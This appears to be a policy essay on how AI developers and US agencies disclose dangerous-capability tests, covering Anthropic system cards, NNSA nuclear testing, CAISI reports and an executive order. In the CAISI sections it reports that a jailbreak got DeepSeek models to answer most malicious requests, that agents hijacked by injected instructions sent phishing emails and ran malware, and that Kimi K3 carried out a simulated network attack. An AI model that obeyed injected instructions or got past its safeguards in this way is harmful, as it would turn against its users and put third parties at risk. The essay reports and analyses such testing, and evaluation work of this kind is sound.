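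Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its thresholds in February 2026, when it adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The Opus 4.6 card, published the same month, still used the CBRN thresholds. The April card for Claude Mythos Preview, the first that Anthropic published under the new version, uses thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also refers to thresholds for those two in its summary of the new policy.

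Anthropic kept much of the old wording. The new lower threshold, CB-1, still applies to models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain weapons and use them. But Anthropic replaced "CBRN weapons" with chemical or biological weapons that have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do far more harm than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

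A reader could easily miss the change. The risk chapter of the Mythos Preview card opens with an orientation for readers of earlier cards, in which Anthropic calls the differences in how it discusses its evaluations "relatively subtle" and lists four points about the new policy. The orientation doesn't mention or explain the removal of two kinds of weapon. Two possible reasons, both guesses, are that Anthropic had no nuclear tests of its own to compare with a threshold, and that a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which no chatbot can supply.

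The policy still addresses nuclear weapons through a general threshold for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic gives weapons development as an example. A model that could do the work of a weapons laboratory might reach that threshold, but one that helped a small group with one difficult step of building a bomb would not. Yet a successful nuclear attack would easily meet the definition of catastrophic risk that Anthropic uses for regulators, which includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths.

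Later documents keep the narrower list. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an August 2026 review of all its models, has headings for revised thresholds on automated AI research and on new chemical and biological weapons, but none for a restored nuclear threshold. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has no nuclear heading either, and Anthropic mentions neither nuclear weapons nor NNSA in its summary of findings or its account of what it measured. In the summary of the Claude Opus 5.5 card, dated 22 September, Anthropic again reports on chemical and biological weapons but does not mention nuclear weapons or NNSA.

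The evidence on Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, is less direct. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the public version's safeguards as covering cybersecurity and biology. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews the system card under headings that follow the card's numbering, and none concerns nuclear risk. But he writes that he focuses on what is new, so he might have skipped a nuclear passage that repeated an old one.

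The missing nuclear heading is only weak evidence that NNSA stopped testing Claude during Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, because Anthropic narrowed its thresholds in February, about four months before parts of the NSA lost access to Claude Mythos 5.

The table shows what each card contains on nuclear testing and, for comparison, the formal verdict on weapons that appears in the same card.

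| Model | Date | Nuclear tester | Does the card call the test classified? | Nuclear risk tested | Formal verdict and the weapons it covers | Nuclear number, threshold or method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | NNSA | No; the information is "sensitive" | "potential nuclear and radiological risks" of Anthropic's models | "does not cross the CBRN-4 threshold" (all four kinds) | Shared threshold only |
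| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | NNSA | No; the information is "sensitive" | Same words | "does not cross" CBRN-4 (all four kinds) | Shared threshold only |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | None in the summary of findings | No mention there | No mention there | "does not pass this threshold" (chemical and biological) | None in the summary |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | None in the summary of findings | No mention there | No mention there | "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" (chemical and biological) | None in the summary |
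| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | None in the summary of findings | No mention there | No mention there | "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" (chemical and biological) | None in the summary |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | None in the executive summary | No mention there | No mention there | "not CB-2 capabilities" (chemical and biological) | None in the summary |

### Biology in the same card

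The Opus 4.5 card shows how much a developer can publish about tests on a dangerous subject. Its account of biology, which immediately follows the nuclear passage, runs for more than ten pages. For each biology test, Anthropic describes what the model had to do, what score would be notable and how the model did, and often says who helped design the test.

| Biology test | Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Standard for comparison |
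|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | Plan the acquisition of a dangerous virus and write the laboratory protocols | 0.845 | Below 0.50 rules the ability out; above 0.80 indicates it |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | The same for a second virus | 0.912 | Same |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Answer questions that combine text and images | 0.477 | Experts averaged 0.221 |
| DNA screening evasion | Design DNA for ten pathogens that works and slips past the checks of companies that make DNA to order | No design did both | A working design for one pathogen that evades several checks |
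| Creative biology | Answer unusual questions about engineering harmless organisms | 0.524 | Biologists with doctorates scored 0.14 on some of the questions |
| Short computational tasks | Analyse and design pathogens with specialist software | Passed the lower mark on 3 of 6 tasks | A lower and an upper mark for each task |
| Bioinformatics | Process raw genetic data and draw conclusions | 0.737 | Experts scored 0.623 on some of the tasks |

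Anthropic describes most of the tests as "rule-out" tests. A low score on one is good evidence that the model lacks an ability, but a high score shows only that the test can no longer rule the ability out. A few are harder "rule-in" tests, on which a high score can indicate that the model has the ability. For the automated tests, the company ran several versions of the model, including some without safeguards, and reported the highest score.

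The nuclear passage has no equivalent details. It does not name a test, describe a task, or give a score, an expert result for comparison, or a threshold for concern. Readers do not learn which version NNSA tested, when, whether the safeguards were on, or whether the people asking the questions were weapons designers or novices. They also cannot see a trend, because the passage gives no earlier result.

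Secrecy explains why the questions, answers and scores by topic are missing, but it doesn't explain the missing test month and model version. The danger of the subject doesn't fully explain the omissions either. Anthropic publishes scores for several biology tests about pathogens that could kill very large numbers of people, while keeping the detailed questions and answers out of the card. The creative biology test asks about harmless organisms so that the test itself does not spread dangerous knowledge.

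A system card can describe what a government tester was trying to find out. Both Opus cards have a separate heading for tests in which CAISI tried to get help with biological weapons from the model. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic says these tests were meant to find out whether the model could suggest accurate protocols and actionable ideas "for biology experts in a national security context". The same card has another heading for CAISI's assessment of the model's cyber abilities. The nuclear passage has much less detail about what its government tester was trying to find out.

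### What readers can do with the numbers

Published scores let readers catch mistakes. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic writes that the model's two long-form virology scores exceeded those of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5 scored 0.845 and 0.912, while Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89 and 0.88, so the first score was actually lower. The next card puts the two models in the right order. The public could not notice a similar mistake in a metric that NNSA sent to Anthropic.

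Readers of system cards can also see when a developer changes a standard. In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) set the "high concern" level on the DNA screening test at a model that evades every screening method for at least one of ten pathogens. By September, in the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic required a model to meet all five grading criteria for all ten pathogens on every method, and it did not explain the difference where it gave the new definition. Claude Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one pathogen, so the choice of definition could matter. The change may be harmless, since Anthropic plans to retire the test because it doubts that a good score means the DNA would work. Readers can still ask about the change, but they would not be able to see a similar change to NNSA's standard.

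Scores can also depend on details of the method. Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test before September and gave results under both versions. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56), but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). The differences are small, and Anthropic does not consider them meaningful. Still, someone who knew only that one model was "more capable than the last" would not know that the order depended on the version of the test.

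The biology sections also show disagreement among experts. For the September card, specialists rated how much Claude Mythos 5.1 would help with a chemical or biological attack on a scale from 0 to 4. A 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and a 4 meant rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. This suggests that the rating depends a lot on the rater, or on how well the rater uses the model. A single summary from NNSA would hide any such split among its testers. NNSA could in principle grade nuclear risk as a whole on a similar scale, since the scale's definitions name no material, component or technique.

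The biology verdict is still hard to check. Anthropic calls the creative biology test a "weak signal" because nobody knows what score would mean that a model could help design a new weapon. By February 2026, Anthropic had found that its automated tests for the higher threshold were largely saturated, meaning models scored too well for the tests to rule anything out. It had to rely mainly on trials with human participants and on experts' opinions. Mowshowitz agreed that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not reach the higher biology threshold but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have reached it. He described the company's judgments in these areas as a matter of "vibes".

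MCNAIR published an independent assessment of the evidence behind the chemical and biological verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1, and noted how much of that evidence comes from tests that need many hours of human work. The nuclear passage contains no evidence, so nobody could review it in the same way.

### What a bad result would have changed

Anthropic says it used automated tests, trials with human participants, attempts by outside experts to get dangerous help, and assessments by third parties to decide which safeguards Claude Opus 4.5 needed before release. NNSA's findings would fit the last category, but Anthropic does not mention them in its account of the decision. In the nuclear passage, it gives them a different purpose, guiding the development of safety measures such as filters. It does not say there whether the metrics arrived before the release or who at the company read them.

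The card also does not say that a bad result would have delayed the release. Under version 2.2 of the policy, a model that crossed a threshold needed stronger protections. A bad nuclear result could therefore have caused a delay only if Anthropic's leaders judged that it put the model over a threshold meant for all four kinds of weapon, and the protections were not ready. The card contains no nuclear score that would have required that judgment. The policy has had no nuclear threshold since version 3.0. Anthropic could still hold back a model after a warning from NNSA, but its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons would not require it to.

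Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only a small number of partners because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company said explicitly that its policy did not require this restriction. It also held a 24-hour internal review of an early version, looking for signs that the model might damage the company's systems, before allowing its own staff to use that version widely. The model passed and became available internally on 24 February. A system card can therefore describe a check, state why the company held it and report that the model passed before the next step, but the nuclear passages in the Opus cards do none of these things.

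Anthropic's biology evidence on Claude Mythos 5 includes an exercise in which six teams had 16 hours to design a defence for crops against an engineered disease, using the model. Three teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had only general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed every specialist team. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI tools. Anthropic judged that the model remained below the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

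In response, the company added filters to the public version, Claude Fable 5, to restrict advanced biology research, and planned to give vetted users access to the unfiltered abilities. It also warned that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt to get those abilities, for example by stealing the model, would have a significant chance of succeeding. It did not describe postponing the release. A reader can trace the decision back to the exercise, and may think the company should have waited.

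In September, Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 and five teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, although the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The result was a little less alarming than the one in June, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

For nuclear risk, the public sees only the safeguard that followed the tests. Anthropic built a filter for nuclear conversations with NNSA's help, so the tests clearly had some effect on how the company protects its models. But the system cards do not show whether NNSA's testers found something alarming or whether the filter was a precaution. They also do not show whether any release had to wait for the filter.

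## What the US government publishes about its tests

The US government also publishes some test results, mostly through CAISI. Since taking that name in June 2025, the unit has released five reports on particular AI models, all from Chinese companies, with scores and comparisons. CAISI's job is to lead "unclassified evaluations", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, so the reports show how much officials will publish when secrecy law doesn't stop them.

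### The DeepSeek reports

CAISI's first report, in September 2025, covered three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

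When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, by giving them malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents running the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

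On 1 May 2026, CAISI published a report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) (CAISI, 2026). The report concluded that the model was about eight months behind the best American ones, a gap estimated from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. It also listed the model's scores on nine benchmarks next to those of American models.

| Test | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
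|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% (estimated from part of the test) | 71% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another programming language | 44% | 78% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 79% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 81% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74% | 79% | 72% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 96% | 91% |
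| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 100% | 92% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 99% | 94% |

To combine the scores, CAISI adapted a method from school examinations that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. It treats a model as a student with ability *θ* and a task as a question with difficulty *δ*. The chance of success is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ* − *δ*)</sup>), so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then put the abilities on a scale where each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each give or take 28. With a lead of 460 points, GPT-5.5 should succeed more than nine times in ten on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

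Readers can use the table to question the conclusion. DeepSeek's model trails GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on three tests and by no more than seven on the other six. It beats Claude Opus 4.6 on four. The large gaps are all on tests that DeepSeek left out of its own technical report. The figures in that report put the model level with American models only about two months old. DeepSeek may have chosen tests that suited its model, or trained the model on material close to the public questions. The model may also be worse at long practical tasks than at exam questions. CAISI says it chose its tests before seeing the results, which answers the suspicion that it picked ones DeepSeek would fail. But outsiders can't inspect PortBench, which is private. Hacking also carries a fifth of the total weight, although CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score on the hacking test from only part of it.

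CAISI also published its test settings, the computing budget for each task and the prices it used in its cost comparison. It reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. A critic who disputes the figure of eight months can use these details to challenge it.

### Three reports and more than forty evaluations

When NIST announced on 5 May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, CAISI had published three reports on particular models. Two were on DeepSeek, and the third, from December 2025, was on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Kimi report compared the model's scores on eight tests of ability with those of three American and three DeepSeek models. CAISI also measured how often the model repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points in four languages.

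Three full reports out of more than 40 evaluations is under 8%, and the true share may be lower. NIST gave the figure of "more than 40 such evaluations" while describing what its agreements with developers make possible, so the total probably counts tests done under those agreements, some of them on unreleased models. CAISI would not have needed an agreement to test a Chinese model that anyone can download. If its reports on Chinese models are outside the total, it had published a full report on none of the evaluations NIST counted. The three reports also exclude anything the unit published before June 2025, while it was still the US AI Safety Institute.

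CAISI's reports cover Chinese models because President Trump's AI Action Plan instructs it to publish evaluations of the leading ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the first report as proof that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The reports include American models for comparison, so readers learn, for example, that GPT-5.5 solved 71% of a set of hard hacking challenges. The reports leave out what CAISI found when a developer gave it an unreleased model with the safeguards removed.

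*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) states that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. CAISI could decline to publish its findings about American models without breaking any promise to the public.

NNSA's public statements contain even less. Its announcements of its lead role in nuclear testing and of its secure cloud system included no test results. The best-known number from its work with Claude, the nuclear classifier's 96% accuracy, came from Anthropic and measures the filter, not the model. Secrecy law explains much of why NNSA discloses so little while CAISI published tables on DeepSeek, but it doesn't explain why CAISI hasn't reported on most of its unclassified tests of American models.

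### The halt

In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced Burns. In May the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no reason. NIST had also emailed the announcement as a bulletin, so the agreements were not secret, but the public no longer had an official page on which to follow them.

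Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, assigned a group of agencies to measure the cyber abilities of AI models. The Commerce Department has only an advisory role in the group.

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's account, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing results within the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, without confirming or explaining the pause.

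The Journal described a pause tied to the order, whose last deadline was 1 August. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports that month. On 8 November, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research. By then Fall had resigned as well, and the head of NIST was acting as director.

### Section 3 of the order

The Federal Register published Executive Order 14409 as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3, which deals with new models, gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to set up a classified way of measuring models and a voluntary arrangement with developers.

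Paragraph (a) requires the agencies to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber abilities and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives no numerical threshold and doesn't describe the abilities that would count. The Congressional Research Service points out that the order doesn't define "covered frontier model", the term on which the arrangement depends. Section 3 doesn't cover biological, chemical or nuclear risks.

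The Director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department. Read strictly, the order has the Director decide where the threshold lies but doesn't name anyone to decide whether a given model is above it. In practice, the NSA probably makes both decisions. NIST, CAISI's parent body, has a consulting role in designing the process, but the order doesn't require the Director to consult it about the determination.

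The order lets the agencies share assessments "as appropriate" with developers and with researchers, who could include academics. It doesn't require the agencies to publish a verdict or the number of models they have tested. Under Section 5, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer cannot sue under it to see its own assessment.

Under paragraph (b), developers can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window. Because 30 days is the maximum, a company could offer only a week. The release to partners could also come well before the public release. A model can change a good deal between the two, and the order doesn't provide for a second test.

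The same paragraph makes the government's access subject to confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure requirements. These protect the company, which is handing over an unreleased product. They could also give the NSA a commercial reason to withhold a result when it has no security reason, and an outsider couldn't tell from the lack of publication which reason applied.

Under paragraph (c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. A developer may therefore stay out of the programme, or take part and release its model even after a bad assessment. The only consequence the order sets for being above the threshold is the offer of early access.

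A secret threshold causes problems for a voluntary scheme. If a government asked developers to submit any model with too much knowledge of a sensitive subject, but kept the limit secret, a careful developer would submit every model, and a careless one could truthfully say it hadn't known that its model qualified. The government might still prefer secrecy, since some developers would otherwise build their models to score just below the limit.

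### The unreleased framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary AI testing framework was complete. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but that the White House would not disclose what was in the final version, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) also found no public document, testing metrics or start date.

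Constantin also reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. The order expressly classifies only the benchmarking process, so the secrecy of the thresholds appears to be a later decision, or at least a later interpretation. Officials are also withholding the framework, but they cannot cite classification as the reason. It describes how companies and agencies will deal with each other, and much of it presumably concerns schedules, contacts and the handling of confidential material.

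At the end of August, the deputy director of the NSA said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part, DiMolfetta reported. In September, the government released 132 pages of records to the group Protect Democracy, which had sued for the policy. Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the records revealed very little.

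By 13 October the administration had not released the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some of what remained unknown: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a company that joins may still share its models with foreign governments. The last question matters particularly to Britain, whose AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests American models before release and often gets its findings into system cards. Transformer noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. If the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, the public could lose one of its better sources of information on American models.

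### What came out after the halt

The halt was only partial. On 17 July, five weeks after the Journal's report, NIST (2026) released an evaluation of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The full 21-page document, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), rates the model's general abilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber abilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

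Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers Moonshot's newest model. They used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University that gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. They also tested Kimi K3 in a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours.

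| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model gained full control of the target | 0 of 41 | Not stated in the text | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They also listed reasons a real network would be harder to attack, such as the simulation having no defenders. They disclosed that problems hosting the model had limited them to a few tests, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability rested on ExploitBench alone.

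The comparison with American models is less open than it was in May, when CAISI named GPT-5.5 and gave its score on a hacking test. The July text gave only an average for the "most cyber-capable" American models, without naming them or stating how many there were. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, also described them as unnamed. The average of 20 out of 41 could come from several similar models or from one very strong model and some weaker ones. Someone could run ExploitBench on the American models that are on sale, but would probably get different results, because the institutes tested them with the system-level safeguards switched off.

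CAISI gave no reason for leaving out the names. The change is consistent with an instruction to publish nothing about the best American models, but the GLM-5.2 assessment from the same month names two American models, both several months old by then.

NIST's list of AI news shows no further report on a particular model after July. In October Scale AI released the results of DualChem, the chemistry test it developed with the unit. Scale ran about 30 leading models on 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop reported that the models were generally about 50% accurate and the best about 67%. They usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them. Its head of policy said that the government must be the one to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.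 No official analysis has appeared yet.

In November the unit published under its own name again, but about methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) requests comments on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", the extra help a person gets from a model. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI.) If the government published a test report on an American model, good guidance would help readers judge it.

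The unit kept reporting on Chinese models until at least July, so the Associated Press was not quite right to say in November that it had stopped publishing its research. The unit has not published a report devoted to an American model since June, but it had not published one under the CAISI name before then either. The halt mainly ended the prospect of such reports and removed the names of the strongest American models from the comparisons.

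### The security case and the objections

The administration has said little publicly about why it wanted the reports stopped. The Journal's sources, as relayed by Gizmodo, said the instruction came as concern grew that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyber attacks or with developing biological weapons. In the order, Trump named hardening American computer systems and protecting American technology from theft by adversaries as policy goals.

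These concerns support a reasonable case for publishing test results for Kimi K3 but not for unreleased American models. Attackers can download Kimi K3 and test it themselves, so they learn little from a report on it, while defenders get a warning. The Kimi K3 report appeared four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the weights. If a report showed that an unreleased American model could take over a browser, foreign intelligence services would learn that the model was worth stealing and roughly how much effort to spend. Companies might also be less willing to submit unfinished models with safeguards off if they expected to see the scores in the news. The Congressional Research Service considers that early review could reveal vulnerabilities sooner, which is a benefit even if the public never hears about them.

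This argument is good for a model that few people can use, but much weaker once the model is on sale. It also doesn't apply to the framework, the list of participants or the number of tests. It would support delaying reports on American models until the developer has had a chance after release to fix what the testers found. The administration has not announced such a delay.

The Federation of American Scientists objects to taking AI results on trust, and its objection applies here too, because outsiders cannot tell whether information is kept secret for security or for convenience. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's successor to report to it informally, and some critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. The AP's report gives no example of this. Others see an advantage, because a tiny unit closer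 to the president may get more money and attention.

The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary structure could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find problems. It also notes that gathering sensitive details of many models in federal systems creates a target for attackers. Outsiders could partly monitor these risks if they knew which developers took part and how long the reviews lasted, but they currently can't check either.

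### The order to close Claude Fable 5 to foreigners

In June 2026, the government barred foreign nationals on security grounds from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to disable both models. According to Transformer, the ban was formally an export control imposed by the Commerce Department. Export controls are compulsory restrictions on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners.

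The no-licence clause in Executive Order 14409, which was at most about two weeks old at the time, did not prevent the order to Anthropic. The clause limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give agencies. A developer could therefore decline the voluntary review, or pass it, and still receive an order like Anthropic's. OpenAI also faced a delay before the administration approved GPT-5.6. The full title of Conner's article includes the phrase "De Facto AI Model Licensing System".

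At the time, the public heard only of a potential security issue. In July the Congressional Research Service summarized the case in one clause, which described a model "showing advanced cyber capabilities". Neither that summary nor Transformer's longer account identifies a test, score or incident that led to the order.

Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that CAISI's head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence. It describes the decision as resulting from a struggle among people with access to the president, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. If that is right, publishing CAISI's results would have shown the public how capable the model was, but perhaps not why the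 government acted.

The order's ban on foreign nationals is a small clue that officials feared other countries would gain a new ability. The ban would make less sense if officials had found a way around the safeguards, since American criminals could use that too. The July figures on Kimi K3 suggest that there was a lead to protect, because the best American models gained full control of a target on 20 of 41 flaws and Kimi K3 on none. But the institutes did not name those models, so readers cannot tell whether Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was among them. Foreign users did have a weaker alternative in GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, one day after the restrictions.

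The government may have lifted the restrictions several weeks later because Anthropic had fixed something, new tests were reassuring, or the original concern had been exaggerated. Transformer's account of the reversal mentions technical meetings between Fall, Anthropic and administration officials, and says Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to reopen access, but it doesn't mention a second test.

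## What a short verdict lets a reader conclude

Senator Warner claimed that an AI tool had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems. An unnamed official described the same test more cautiously to the Associated Press, saying that finding vulnerabilities within hours did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. Neither account included enough detail for a reader to choose between them.

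A reassuring verdict is just as hard to interpret. Suppose an agency announced that a new model raised "no significant concern" about nuclear weapons. The phrase is invented, but it resembles the language officials and companies use.

### What "no significant concern" leaves out

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover question-and-answer tests in chemistry and biology, but most apply equally well to nuclear or cyber tests. A bare verdict would meet almost none of them. The table lists the facts that matter most and shows how much two honest uses of the same phrase could differ.

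| Missing fact | Reassuring possibility | Worrying possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Testers covered every stage of building a weapon | They looked only for leaked design secrets |
| Comparison | The model adds little to what a novice finds with a search engine | It adds little to what a weapons designer already knows |
| Threshold | Testers set a strict limit in advance | They chose a lenient one after seeing the results |
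| Number of trials | Hundreds of attempts failed | Ten attempts failed |
| Effort to draw out the ability | Specialists spent weeks on it | Testers typed in questions and accepted refusals |
| Model version and safeguards | The final model failed with its safeguards off | Filters blocked an earlier version's answers |
| Judges | Several experts agreed independently | One person decided, or outvoted experts disagreed |

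The word "concern" can refer to different things. Anthropic had experts rate both how much Claude Mythos 5.1 would help with a chemical or biological attack and whether each resulting plan would work. The biology experts' median rating for help was 2 out of 4, while the experts as a group rated the plans as largely feasible. An official could base a mild verdict on the first rating or a grave one on the second.

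The user's skill matters too. Reviewers of the same exercise found that people who knew how to challenge the model's advice tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. Anthropic's science fellows also tried to design a dangerous agent, and their plans were only marginally feasible. A model can therefore help a specialist but mislead a beginner, so a verdict about one doesn't apply to the other.

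The threshold determines what a pass means. McCaslin and colleagues describe a multiple-choice test of laboratory skills on which science students score 60%. They would treat a score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill, because the test is easier than the real work. A higher score would be only minor evidence of that skill. They also want testers to disclose whether they set such thresholds before running the test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, likewise asks that reports include decision criteria fixed in advance and any unresolved disputes over interpretation.

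The number of trials limits how much a failure can prove. A model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail all ten trials in about one of every twenty ten-trial tests. Ten straight failures could therefore still mean a success rate of about a quarter. With a hundred straight failures, the equivalent figure is about 3%.

The effort testers put into bringing out a model's abilities is harder to express as a number. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which better prompting and software tools raised a model's scores to those of a much larger model. They also note that removing safeguards does not always reveal more ability. In two chemical and biological tests, a version of an OpenAI model with safeguards scored higher than one without, perhaps because the extra training that removed the refusals also did some damage to the model's abilities.

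A verdict of low risk may depend on a model's safeguards rather than on what the model can do. Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. It still considers the catastrophic risk from such weapons low, though not negligible, because of protections such as filters and access controls. An agency could give the same verdict on a model that contains no dangerous information and on one that contains a great deal behind a good filter, but only the second verdict would become false if someone got past the filter.

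### What a clean verdict does to the odds

An example with invented figures shows how much these missing facts matter. Of 1,000 new models, 100 would give dangerous help, so before any test a given model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. An agency tests all 1,000, and its test wrongly flags 10% of the 900 safe models, so 810 safe models pass.

If the test catches a share *s* of dangerous models, the chance that a model with a clean verdict is dangerous is 0.1(1 − *s*) / [0.1(1 − *s*) + 0.81].

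| Dangerous models the test catches | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a model with a clean verdict is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 50 | 810 | 5.8% |
| 20% | 80 | 810 | 9.0% |

A clean verdict from the best of these tests lowers a reader's estimate of the risk to about an eighth of what it was, while one from the worst barely changes it. The public announcement would be identical for all three tests, so the reader can't tell which one the agency used. A reader who thought the three equally likely would put the risk at about 5.4% after a clean verdict.

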